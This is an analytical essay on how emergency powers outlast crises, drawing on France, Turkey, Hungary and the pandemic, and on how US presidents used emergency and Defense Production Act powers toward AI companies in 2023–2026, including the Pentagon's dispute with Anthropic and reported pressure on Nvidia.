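Emergency powers persist most visibly when governments renew them. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* of a study of five countries, Hungary had been under successive and sometimes overlapping emergencies since 2015, first over migration, then Covid-19, then the war in Ukraine. The government often used its emergency powers for matters unrelated to the declared crisis.

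Time limits do not always stop governments from prolonging emergencies. Egypt's 2014 constitution limits an emergency to three months, with one three-month extension if two-thirds of parliament consents. From 2017 until October 2021, the government let each emergency lapse after six months and declared a new one a day or two later. An article on Verfassungsblog contrasts Egypt with Mexico, whose constitution also provides for oversight by courts and the legislature, and which by 2020 had declared only one emergency, in 1942. But Mexico's present safeguards date from 2011, so they cannot explain the decades of restraint before that.

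When emergency powers move into ordinary law, the emergency can end without much changing. Turkey is an extreme example. President Recep Tayyip Erdogan declared an emergency after a failed coup in 2016 and ended it in 2018. During the emergency, Turkey adopted a new constitution that gave the president sweeping authority to govern by decree. A researcher who counted only the days under a declared emergency would record two years and miss the powers that remained afterward.

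Agencies can persist without any emergency law. In 2002 the US Congress merged 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security, which has no expiry date and does not depend on the emergency that President George W. Bush declared in 2001. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in The University of Chicago Law Review, tentatively concludes that terrorist attacks are most likely to weaken a democracy through the growth of the state and damage to democratic politics, with emergency powers themselves in third place. One reason may be that nobody has to vote every year to keep an agency, and its staff and budget give many people a reason to defend it.

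### France, 2015–2021

In France, emergency powers became ordinary law through a series of votes that each seemed reasonable at the time. On the night of 13 November 2015, gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris, and President François Hollande's government declared a state of emergency. Under a law of 1955, the cabinet could do this alone for only twelve days. After that parliament had to pass a law with a new end date, which is a much stricter rule than the American one. Parliament passed six such laws:

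| Date of the law | Emergency extended to | Main occasion |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2015 | February 2016 | The Paris attacks |
| 19 February 2016 | May 2016 | The continuing threat |
| 20 May 2016 | July 2016 | The European football championship and the Tour de France |
| 21 July 2016 | January 2017 | An attack in Nice |
| 19 December 2016 | July 2017 | The presidential and parliamentary elections |
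| 11 July 2017 | 1 November 2017 | Time to pass a replacement law |

France's state of emergency let officials search homes without a judge's approval and confine people to their homes for up to twelve hours a day. The police carried out more than 4,000 of these searches. The government also put about two dozen environmental activists under house arrest to keep them away from protests at the Paris climate conference, a purpose unrelated to terrorism.

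On 14 July 2016 Hollande announced that he would let the emergency end later that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and a week later parliament extended the emergency for another six months. Probably no government would have ended it that week. Even when there has been no recent attack, a government that ends an emergency risks being blamed for the next one, while critics of an extension can rarely prove that it was unnecessary.

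President Emmanuel Macron let France's state of emergency expire on 1 November 2017, two days after he signed a law that gave the authorities four similar powers outside an emergency. They can now set up security zones, close places of worship, restrict a suspect's movements and search homes. The Sénat (2021), the upper house of parliament, describes these measures as inspired by the state of emergency.

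The new powers are milder than the old ones. A judge has to approve a home search in advance, and officials cannot confine a suspect to an area smaller than his municipality. In a commentary, the Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews French laws, described the measures as special police rules limited to preventing terrorism. It considered them neither a simple copy of emergency powers nor quite ordinary law. The limit to terrorism should rule out using them against climate protesters.

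Parliament also set the four powers to expire on 31 December 2020, then extended them to 31 July 2021, according to the Conseil national des barreaux (2021), the national body for French lawyers. On 30 July, Macron signed a law that made them permanent by repealing the paragraph that contained the end date (*LOI no 2021-998 du 30 juillet 2021*, Journal officiel, 2021). In the bill it sent to the Assemblée nationale, the government cited three years of experience with the measures and a threat that remained very high throughout the country.

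The French sunset clause did some good, because it made parliament examine the powers twice and gave members several years of evidence to consider. But it could only work as a limit if a majority at some point thought the danger had passed. Terrorism is a permanent possibility, so the government could give the same reason for keeping the powers at any future date.

### The ratchet effect

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), Robert Higgs argued that American government had grown largely through wars and depressions. In each crisis it took on new tasks, and afterwards it gave up only some of them, a pattern known as the ratchet effect.

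Suppose a government spends 10 percent of national income before a war and 30 percent at its height. After the war it cuts 16 of the 20 added points, which leaves spending at 14 percent. A second war of the same size raises spending to 34 percent, and the same cut afterward brings it down to 18. The government has reversed four-fifths of each increase, but its spending as a share of national income is still 80 percent higher than before the first war.

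Higgs gave several explanations for why some of the growth in government outlasts a crisis. Agencies and businesses that benefit from a wartime programme lobby to keep it. Court rulings that uphold emergency measures become precedents. People get used to a larger government, and some come to want one. Higgs cared more about the range of things a government controls than about its budget, which makes his theory more interesting but harder to test.

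The main difficulty is knowing what would have happened without the crisis. If spending in the example would have risen from 10 to 13 percent in peacetime, the first war caused only one of the four extra points. Sweden stayed out of both world wars, yet its public spending still passed half of national income by 1980. Anyone who only compares spending before and after a war will blame the war for growth that had other causes.

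Spending also sometimes falls nearly to its prewar level. The American federal government spent about 10 percent of national income in 1940, more than 40 percent in 1944 and less than 12 percent in 1948. Spending settled at a much higher level only after the Korean War began, when the Cold War gave the government a continuing reason to keep a large army. Higgs's supporters could point to the withholding of income tax from wages, which Congress introduced in 1943 and never abolished. Whether a crisis produced a ratchet therefore depends partly on which power one looks at. When the war ended, Britain likewise stopped detention without trial but kept taxes high.

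A crisis can leave the executive with less power than it had before. After Indira Gandhi's Emergency, which began in 1975, India made emergencies harder to declare than they had been before it. The ratchet effect is common and worth watching for, but the exceptions are too important to call it a general law.

### Do emergencies weaken democracy?

*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) presents what it describes as the first statistical test of whether states of emergency are linked to autocratization, a measurable decline in a regime's democratic attributes. Using data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016, it found that democratic decline was 75 percent more likely under a state of emergency.

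Lührmann and Rooney had explained their method a year earlier in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), an article for general readers. Their measure of democracy comes from the Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) Institute in Sweden, which collects ratings from more than 3,000 country experts. The ratings showed 54 cases in which a democracy eroded substantially or broke down. They combined these data with two sources on declared emergencies and adjusted for other influences on democracy, such as economic development and inequality.

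Their first draft, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the increase at 59 percent. Both versions cover 60 democracies over the same years, so the change presumably comes from how the researchers defined or analysed the data. Both found an increase, but the estimates differ by 16 points and should not be taken as exact.

The risk after a 75 percent increase also depends on the starting risk. Sixty democracies over 43 years make at most 2,580 country-years, so if all 54 declines happened among them, the average risk was roughly 2 percent a year. The real figure is probably somewhat higher, since many of these countries were democracies for only part of the period. If the risk without an emergency is 2 percent a year, a 75 percent increase raises it to 3.5 percent, and the first draft's 59 percent increase raises it to about 3.2 percent.

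In any year, fewer than 4 in 100 democracies under an emergency would start to decline, but the difference in risk between countries with and without an emergency grows when emergencies last. Over ten years, the chance of a decline would be about 18 percent for a country with no emergency and 30 percent for a country under one the whole time.

None of this proves that emergencies cause the decline, because leaders who want more power also declare more emergencies. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 democracies, declaring an emergency has no effect on the risk of decline. The yearly risk is 5 percent in the 200 countries whose leaders want more power and 1 percent in the other 800. If 100 leaders from each group declare an emergency, six of the 200 countries with an emergency will decline within a year, or 3 percent. Twelve of the 800 countries without one will also decline, or 1.5 percent,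 so emergencies will appear to double the risk even though they have no effect on it.

Another problem is that the crises themselves, such as a civil war or an attempted coup, can damage a democracy whether or not anyone declares an emergency. Lührmann and Rooney can adjust for a country's income, but not for its president's hidden intentions. They seem well aware of this. In the full title of their first draft, they called emergencies a symptom of decline as well as an accelerator, and in Good Authority they wrote that emergencies and decline "coincide".

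They also reported that when a serious decline in democracy coincided with an emergency, democracy went on to break down in 86 percent of cases. That is only slightly above the overall rate, since about four in five democracies that begin to decline break down. If emergencies have an effect, it may be mostly on whether a decline begins.

*The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz's study of consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018, separates emergencies by cause. Those declared over natural disasters were not linked to democratic decline, while those declared over man-made events inside the country were. Leaders have a lot of freedom to decide that a wave of protests is an emergency, but they cannot cause an earthquake. This suggests that much of the danger lies in who declares an emergency and why. The finding does not rule out danger from the powers themselves, since a government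 fighting a flood has little use for the power to arrest its critics. Peltz also found abuse less likely in countries with an independent high court and an opposition able to investigate the government.

Case studies are better at showing how emergency powers damage democracy. The Israel Democracy Institute compared South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey, all of which had been democracies for at least fifteen years before they declined. In Turkey, the government used the 2016 emergency to jail more than 40,000 people and dismiss more than 140,000 from their jobs, according to Good Authority. With so many critics in prison or out of work and many news outlets shut, the public had little chance to debate the constitution that gave Erdogan his permanent powers. The emergency very likely contributed to Turkey's decline.

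But the researchers picked these five countries because they had declined, so the comparison cannot show how often emergencies lead to decline. The institute acknowledges that many democracies have come through emergencies intact. It also found that leaders often get similar powers without formally declaring an emergency. In 2000, Venezuela's National Assembly passed a temporary law that let President Hugo Chávez legislate alone, and he issued 49 decrees under it. A study that counts only formal declarations would leave out cases like this.

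### Emergencies that break the rules

*Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examines whether governments obey their own constitutions when they declare an emergency. The researchers collected 853 declarations and judged 115 of them, about 13 percent, unlawful. Autocratic governments broke the rules more often than democratic ones. According to an earlier summary of the study, unlawful emergencies followed political turmoil more often than natural disasters, which fits Peltz's results. Among the 97 emergencies declared in response to domestic events, the researchers found more unlawful ones in countries in recession and in countries whose constitutions accept many different grounds for an emergency.

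They also found that emergencies were more likely to be unconstitutional in countries where a second chamber of parliament has to approve them, which complicates the case for more safeguards. Perhaps a government that needs two votes is more tempted to skip one. Or each extra requirement may simply be another rule to break, in which case a country with very few rules would have very few violations.

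For the same reason, the other 738 declarations were not necessarily harmless. The Reichstag Fire Decree, which Hindenburg signed under Article 48, suspended only rights that the article allowed him to suspend. A count of unlawful emergencies measures how often governments break the law, but it is a poor measure of the harm they do lawfully.

### Do stronger powers save lives?

The usual defence of emergency powers is that they help a government protect people. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022) tested this in *Emergencies* using natural disasters, because a government cannot choose when a flood or an earthquake happens. They studied up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, in years when a disaster affected at least one in every thousand inhabitants, for up to 1,511 observations.

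They split their constitutional scores into two parts, one for how easily a government could declare an emergency and one for the powers it then gained, such as seizing property or censoring the press. They estimated how the number of deaths varied with those scores, adjusting for the number of people affected, the country's population and income, its form of government and several other factors.

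More people died in countries whose constitutions gave the executive more emergency power. The power to suspend basic rights accounted for most of this result. How easily a government could declare an emergency made no clear difference to deaths overall, but respect for rights declined more where declaring one was easy. By these measures, the worst emergency constitution makes an emergency easy to declare and lets the executive suspend rights freely.

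Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power and neglect the rescue work. Their example is Rafael Trujillo, who declared martial law and imposed emergency taxes after a hurricane struck the Dominican Republic in the early 1930s, and turned his regime into one of the region's longest dictatorships.

They found no significant difference between governments that had declared an emergency and governments that had not, which fits this explanation badly. If leaders were misusing emergency powers, the extra deaths should come mainly when they had those powers. The estimates are imprecise, so the study may have missed a real difference. But countries with very generous emergency clauses may also have other weaknesses, such as poor local administration, that make disasters deadlier. This is possible even though disasters strike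 more or less at random, because countries do not get their constitutions that way. The study is good evidence against the claim that stronger powers save lives, and weaker evidence that they increase deaths.

### The pandemic as a test

Covid-19 let researchers compare how governments responded to the same threat at nearly the same time. Italy declared an emergency on 31 January 2020, and 99 governments, about half the world's total, had done so by 10 May. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *This Time is Different*, studied this first wave and found that many governments used the pandemic as a pretext to restrict the media. They also found that many used executive decrees as a substitute for declaring an emergency, so governments that hadn't declared one were not necessarily operating under normal rules. One of V-Dem's nine criteria for identifying violations of democratic standards during the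 pandemic was an expansion of executive power with no sunset clause and no oversight.

These studies covered the early months, so they do not show how many of the 99 emergencies later ended. Most seem to have ended by 2023. Spain's ended in May 2021, Italy's in March 2022 and the American one in April 2023. Hungary's government declared a new emergency over the war in Ukraine in May 2022, just before the pandemic emergency was due to expire.

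That is a better record than the ratchet effect would suggest, and the nature of the restrictions probably explains part of it. Lockdowns and travel bans were expensive and applied to nearly everyone, including the government's own voters, who wanted them to stop. Powers that affect only a few unpopular people, such as terrorism suspects, do not create the same pressure to end them. People could also see for themselves that the pandemic was fading.

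In *Covid and the Constitution* (2026), Bjørnskov and Voigt returned to the question of legality and found that the usual pattern reversed during the pandemic, when unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies. Permissive emergency clauses raised the risk, as one might expect, but so did a stronger rule of law.

In July 2021 Spain's constitutional court ruled that the strict lockdown of spring 2020 had been unconstitutional. The government had declared a "state of alarm", the mildest kind of emergency in Spanish law, and the judges held that confining almost the whole population required a more serious kind, which parliament has to authorise in advance. An autocracy with vague laws and obedient judges might have imposed the same lockdown without breaking any rule. Democracies also had to act quickly under laws that weren't written for a pandemic of this size. So unlawfulness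 in 2020 was probably a weaker sign of bad intentions than in earlier emergencies. The Spanish ruling came more than a year after the lockdown ended, too late to spare anyone the confinement.

### Four states that weakened their governors

American governors have emergency powers under state law, and they used them heavily in 2020 to close businesses and schools. In at least four states, the reaction left the governor with less power than before the pandemic. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites all four as examples of rules that came too late.

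| State | Who set the limit | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | The state supreme court, October 2020 | The court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely |
| Kentucky | The legislature, over the governor's veto, February 2021 | Many emergency orders lapse after 30 days unless the legislature extends them |
| Ohio | The legislature, over the governor's veto, March 2021 | Emergencies lapse after 90 days unless the legislature extends them, and it can end them sooner |
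| Pennsylvania | Voters, May 2021 | Emergencies lapse after 21 days unless the legislature extends them, and it can end them without the governor's signature |

A 1976 Michigan law required the legislature's approval to extend an emergency beyond 28 days. When the legislature refused to extend the emergency in April 2020, Governor Gretchen Whitmer kept it in force under a 1945 law that had never been repealed and did not require legislative approval.

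In June 2020, Pennsylvania's legislature voted to end the state's COVID-19 emergency, but the state's highest court held that the governor could veto the vote. Less than a year later, voters amended the state constitution to remove that veto. Since *Chadha* in 1983, the president has likewise been able to veto a vote by Congress to end an emergency. Congress has not solved this problem, partly because the federal constitution is much harder to amend.

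The Cato Institute calls these reforms "reactive and unnecessarily partisan" and would rather have states settle the rules before a crisis. The charge of partisanship has some support, since Michigan, Kentucky and Pennsylvania all had Democratic governors and Republican legislatures. But in Ohio, Republican legislators overrode a governor of their own party, Mike DeWine. Partisan rivalry can also give legislators a motive to review emergency laws, which had gone unreformed for decades. DeWine warned that Ohio's new law would slow the response to the next outbreak. He may be right, since a deadlier disease could arrive when the legislature and the governor are not cooperating.

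### Who was using the powers

None of these studies measures whether control within the executive passed to fewer people. An emergency in which twenty ministers argued over every order would look the same in their data as one that a prime minister's son ran by telephone.

This also affects what counts as a return to normal. A prime minister who has got used to deciding everything with four colleagues may continue to do so after the emergency laws have lapsed, and a researcher would still record a complete recovery. A successor might also keep the practice because it is convenient.

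Better records, such as India's written cabinet decisions and South Korea's cabinet minutes, would help researchers learn how many people took part in a declaration and whether any objected. Researchers would still need another source, probably officials' testimony, to find out who gave the orders in the months that followed.

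## Emergency powers and AI companies in the United States, 2023–2026

American officials have already used emergency powers on the AI industry. President Joe Biden made companies report on their most powerful models, and President Donald Trump declared an energy emergency partly to get electricity to data centres. Trump's defence secretary threatened to compel Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to supply the military on the Pentagon's terms. According to a press report that the Pentagon denies, he and his colleagues later discussed putting similar pressure on the chipmaker Nvidia.

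Of these episodes, only the energy measures depended mainly on a declared emergency. The others involved ordinary purchasing law or the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct private companies to serve national defence needs. The yearly renewals and congressional votes meant to control national emergencies therefore had little bearing on those other episodes.

### What the DPA permits

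Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) at the start of the Korean War. Its strongest powers are in Title I, and the simplest of these is the priority order, which moves the government to the front of a company's queue. If a factory has promised a hundred engines to an airline and the air force places a priority order for twenty, the factory has to build the air force's engines first. The Pentagon routinely places priority orders, including for software.

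Title I also lets the president force a company to accept a contract, and allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the main examples: the government rationed aluminium and copper during the Korean War, and redirected vaccines and test kits during the pandemic. But James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, has found that presidents have barely used the allocation power since the 1950s, so judges have said little about its limits.

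Title III lets the government offer loans, subsidies and purchase commitments to companies that expand production. Title VII lets it demand information from industry and lets competing companies make voluntary agreements with the government to solve a supply problem together. In June 2026, during the war with Iran, Trump activated the voluntary agreement provision for munitions makers and delegated it to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, as CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* describes.

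A president can use Title I of the Defense Production Act (DPA) without declaring an emergency. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), he only has to consider an order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". Before controlling how a material is distributed, he must also find that it is scarce and essential to defence, but nobody outside the executive has to agree with him. The DPA is a borderline case of an emergency power because Congress wrote it for a war but presidents can use it at any time.

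Presidents have used the Defense Production Act (DPA) for increasingly varied purposes. Biden used it for clean energy. In April 2026 Trump used it for oil refining, coal power and gas pipelines, and a White House official told reporters that the Energy Department needed the orders to spend money Congress had already approved, according to Axios' *Trump invokes Cold War law in move to boost energy supply* (2026). Grabow's Cato Institute essay *The Defense Production Act* (2026) calls the law "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention".

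### An expiry date that keeps moving

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it, and Congress has recently renewed it for only a few months at a time. Those provisions expired on 30 September 2025, and in November Congress revived them until 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). In December 2025 Congress extended them to 30 September 2026.

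Congress last extended the DPA in a stopgap funding law that Trump signed in early September. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of part of that law, would move the DPA's expiry to 11 December 2026. The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defence production among the programmes that the final version extended. In early December, party leaders were still negotiating another stopgap, to last until late March, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). If Congress does not renew the DPA in that stopgap or another bill, most of its powers will lapse again. A few provisions, including the one on voluntary agreements, have no expiry date.

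Congress can hardly reconsider the Defense Production Act properly when its renewal is one clause in a bill that keeps the government open. Members who dislike the law can vote against renewing it only by voting against the entire bill and risking a shutdown.

The DPA Modernization Act, which a House committee approved 41 to 0 in April 2026, would extend the law to 2031 but let the president use Title I only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. A defence bill that would also renew the DPA through 2031 passed the House in July by only 216 votes to 212, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*.

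The emergency requirement would be an improvement, because the president would have to name a danger publicly and a company could argue in court that an order was unrelated to that danger. But it would not be a strong check, because the president could declare the emergency himself.

### The reporting duty of 2023

Biden was the first president to apply the DPA to AI companies. Section 4.2 of his executive order of 30 October 2023 required companies training very large models to report to the Commerce Department. They had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do something dangerous. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, more than any publicly known model had used at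 the time.

The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University, noted that Biden took his authority for this from the Defense Production Act. He relied on the power to gather information in Title VII, which let him ask what a company was doing but not order it to stop.

Republicans called the order overreach, and some of them objected that there was no national emergency over AI. Title VII does not require one, so they were wrong about the statute, but their objection makes more sense as a complaint about purpose. Congress wrote the DPA to help the government obtain things it needed, such as steel, and Biden was using it to monitor a product he thought might be dangerous. His defenders could reply that officials cannot judge whether a model threatens national defence if they don't know it exists.

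One part of the same section did rely on a national emergency, which Obama had declared over foreign hacking in 2015. Biden used that emergency and IEEPA, the law behind most sanctions, to tell cloud computing companies to report foreign customers who were training large models that could be useful for cyberattacks.

Biden and his White House staff made the decision, and Congress never voted on it. The order was public, though, and in 2024 the Commerce Department asked for comments on a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. It had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. (He signed his own order on frontier models in June 2026.) An election therefore ended the reporting duty after about fifteen months, which is quick for emergency law. But because a president could create or end the duty by executive order, the government's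 knowledge of what the largest AI companies were building depended on who was president.

### The energy emergency

On the day he revoked Biden's order, Trump declared a national energy emergency under the National Emergencies Act. He said the country's energy supply was inadequate and that demand from new technology would soon worsen the shortfall. Three days later he told business leaders at Davos that AI would require a huge increase in electricity, and that he could use the emergency to approve power plants beside data centres without years of waiting.

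The declaration required federal agencies to look for emergency procedures in the laws they already administered. In April 2025 the Interior Department announced that it would finish some environmental reviews in 14 days and the most complex ones in about 28, instead of one or two years. The Energy Department has also ordered ageing coal plants to stay open, starting with one in Michigan that was about to close. It issued these orders under a separate 1935 law, which limits each order to 90 days, and has issued new ones as they expired.

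Power shortages near data centres are a real problem, and approving a gas plant in two weeks may well help solve it. But Trump's definition of energy left out wind and solar power, which are among the fastest kinds of generation to build. A government worried only about the shortage would probably have included them.

The president also made this declaration alone. In February 2025, Senate Democrats forced a vote to end it and lost 47 to 52.

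On 1 December 2026 the House gave final approval, by 249 votes to 176, to a law that sets a general two-year limit for the largest environmental reviews and shortens the time for lawsuits, according to The Ritz Herald. Its supporters say it will also make big technology companies help pay for grid upgrades. Congress took almost two years longer to act than Trump did, and the law allows reviews to take much longer than 28 days. But 46 House Democrats and 15 Democratic senators voted for it, and the next president cannot revoke it by executive order.

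### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic supplied Claude to the Pentagon under a contract that barred the military from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. But in January 2026, Hegseth ordered the department to allow "any lawful use" in all its AI contracts within 180 days.

Government officials said they had no plans to do either of the things Anthropic feared, and that laws and the military's own rules already restricted both. Their main argument was that, within those limits, commanders who answer to an elected president should decide how to use the tools they have bought, just as the air force, not the manufacturer, chooses a bomber's targets. They also worried about depending on a supplier with its own view of what is acceptable. An officer might find in the middle of an operation that the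 supplier disputes what he is doing, or that the model behaves unexpectedly.

Anthropic answered that current models were not reliable enough to kill people without human judgement, and that mistakes would endanger soldiers as well as civilians. On surveillance, it argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can legally buy a great deal of data about Americans, and a model can assemble millions of scattered records into detailed pictures of people's lives, which no team of analysts could do. "Any lawful use" would therefore permit uses that legislators had never considered. Anthropic also said that it could not switch off or alter a model running on the military's classified systems, and that the Pentagon could buy from another company if it disliked the terms.

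Both sides had a good argument about legitimacy. Voters had not elected Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to make military policy. However, removing the limits would have left the decision to the officials who were asking for more freedom, because Congress had not voted on these uses either. Rozenshtein thinks that Congress should have written the rules, and that doing so would have prevented the dispute.

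### The threat of 24 February

Hegseth met Amodei on Tuesday, 24 February 2026, and gave him until Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth said the government might use the DPA to compel him if he refused, and also threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein points out that these threats are hard to reconcile, because the designation implies that the company's product is a danger to the military, while using the DPA implies that the military cannot do without it.

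Rozenshtein's main point is that the DPA's reach depends on what exactly the government demands. He distinguishes mere priority access, which was not in dispute, from two more serious possibilities:

| Demand | The government's best argument | The company's best argument | Who has the stronger case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude as other customers get it, but sooner | This is an ordinary priority order | Very little | The government, clearly |
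| Claude without the two contract limits | It is the same model on different terms, and the president may set conditions when he allocates a service | The limits are part of the product, and nobody can buy Claude without them | Uncertain, though the broad wording on allocation helps the government |
| A version of Claude retrained to remove its safety restrictions | The DPA's definition of services includes developing critical technology | This is a new product, and the DPA does not clearly let the government order one | Probably the company |

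The disagreement over new products arises because the law does not say whether agencies can make a company accept contracts for things it does not normally make. Some agencies have claimed that they can. Baker thinks Congress would have had to authorize this clearly. A Commerce Department regulation also lets a company reject an order for an item it does not supply, unless the department directs otherwise.

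Rozenshtein expected the major questions doctrine to count against an ambitious use of the Defense Production Act (DPA). Three justices had just applied the doctrine to the tariffs Trump imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). He may be right, but the DPA, unlike IEEPA, is explicitly about directing the economy.

His closest precedent for forced retraining is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused because Congress had chosen not to grant that authority. The Pentagon would have had a stronger case, since the FBI relied on a much weaker statute. Anthropic could also have argued that training a model involves editorial choices, and that forcing it to remove restrictions would compel speech in violation of the First Amendment. The courts have not settled this question.

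A company that ignores a DPA order faces criminal penalties. Rozenshtein therefore expected Anthropic to comply under protest and ask a judge to suspend the order within days. But he also thought Hegseth did not have to win in court, because a credible threat might be enough to change the company's behaviour. The uncertainty about the law probably helped the government. Other leading AI companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, so Anthropic was on its own.

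### Two posts on 27 February

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was about to take unprecedented steps against Anthropic, a company worth $380 billion.

The government did not use the DPA when the deadline came. Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then posted that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no company working with the military could do any business with it. The Pentagon formally notified Anthropic in early March.

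The designation rests on two procurement laws, not on a state of emergency. Congress passed them because it feared that a hostile power might sabotage military computer systems or hide something in them, and they let officials exclude a supplier who creates that risk. Officials have to make written findings and notify congressional committees, but they do not have to declare an emergency, and Congress does not have to approve or renew the exclusion. Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings went far beyond these laws, which cover government contracts and give him no control over whom a contractor does other business with.

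Very few people made these decisions. Hegseth and Emil Michael, the undersecretary who ran the negotiations, handled the dispute for the Pentagon, and Trump decided for the rest of the government. Their decisions affected every agency that used Claude, and nobody outside the executive branch had to approve them beforehand.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued on 9 March. It had to bring two cases because challenges under one of the procurement laws go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. The rest of the dispute went to a trial court in San Francisco.

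On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked Trump's order and the designation before her, finding it likely that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. The government had argued that it was reacting to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, which was conduct the First Amendment does not protect, and that it could not trust a supplier that might interfere with its own model during a war.

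On 8 April three judges in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some harm that money could not repair, but they gave more weight to the government's need to control its supply of AI while the country was fighting Iran. Courts have often deferred to the government in this way during wartime. The judges did not decide whether the designation was lawful, and they agreed to hear the case quickly.

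The two decisions conflict less than they seem to, because the judges were applying different laws and the Washington court was mainly considering who would suffer more from a few months' delay. As a result, civilian agencies could go on using Claude while the Pentagon could keep Anthropic out of its contracts.

In her final ruling on 27 August, six months after the two posts, Lin held that the designation was unlawful and that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*. She wrote in the 59-page ruling that invoking national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", which recalls what Justice O'Connor wrote about prisoners in *Hamdi*.

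Her strongest evidence was that the Pentagon had continued to pursue work with Anthropic after designating it, which is odd if officials suspected the company of sabotage. The government might say that it needed Claude until it had a replacement, and that a department can distrust a supplier it depends on. This is a fair reply to the charge of inconsistency, but it does less to explain why officials chose a label meant for saboteurs when they could have let the contract end.

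After the ruling, Anthropic said it wanted to work productively with the government on national security. Axios expected the government to appeal. Lin's ruling did not require the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic again. It also left open whether the Pentagon could exclude the company under the other law, because the second designation was still before the court in Washington.

The courts were the only outside check that had much effect. They gave Anthropic some protection within a month, faster than in most of the earlier American cases, including the steel seizure of 1952. But Anthropic could afford to fight two lawsuits and lose a large customer while it waited. A start-up that depended on one military contract might have accepted the new terms instead.

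### Nvidia's chief executive

Nvidia designs most of the chips that companies use to train frontier models.

The Washington Post then reported that Pentagon leaders had discussed using the DPA to press the company to take him back. The Post cited three unnamed people, according to a detailed summary by the entertainment site Attack of the Fanboy. They said that Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, were among the officials in the discussions, and two of them said that Emil Michael also took part. The argument was that Huang mattered to national security because Nvidia did.

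The Defense Production Act does not let the president appoint a company's chief executive. An administration official said it could still serve as a warning, because the government could make Nvidia shift production to military projects, which would disrupt its plans and reduce its profits.

The Pentagon denies all of this. An official, who also declined to be named, said the conversations "never happened" and that neither Hegseth nor the other two had made any such proposal. Hindustan Times' *Pentagon denies Hegseth, other officials weighed using Cold War-era law* carries the same denial. No document has settled which account is right. Even the Post's sources did not claim that anyone had drafted an order, and it is unclear whether the idea ever reached Trump or Nvidia. A person familiar with the board's thinking said its members had not felt threatened.

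There is much less doubt that the president intervened. Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law to force Nvidia* reports that Trump confirmed calling into a board meeting to press for Huang's return. He also asked Vice President JD Vance to help arrange it, and later took the credit. The call required no emergency power, but a board that hears from the president must consider what else he could do to the company.

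Two specialists doubted that the DPA would have worked. Peter Harrell, a lawyer at Georgetown, did not see how the law could put Huang back in his job. Bill Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute, who studies the DPA, said that its text did not support locking Nvidia into government contracts for this purpose. They may well be right, but a court could not have ruled on the question unless the government had issued an order. Rozenshtein quotes a similar observation by Baker about the DPA in general, that officials can sometimes get what they want in consultations merely because the authority is available.

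Greenwalt thought that export controls would have pressured Nvidia more effectively, because the company needs the government's permission to sell its most advanced chips in some countries. A permanent 2018 law authorizes those controls, and the government can tighten them without declaring an emergency.

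## Whether transformative AI would be treated as an emergency

On 2 December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders told the US Senate that he considered AI "a national emergency". The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a "National Emergency"* describes the speech as a call for Donald Trump to act, but in the passages it quotes, Sanders asks Congress to act, and the "Mr. President" he addresses is the senator presiding over the chamber.

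His speech had no legal effect, because only the president can declare a national emergency. Presidents keep dozens of legal emergencies in force that most Americans have never heard of. The public can also be very alarmed about something without the government invoking any emergency law.

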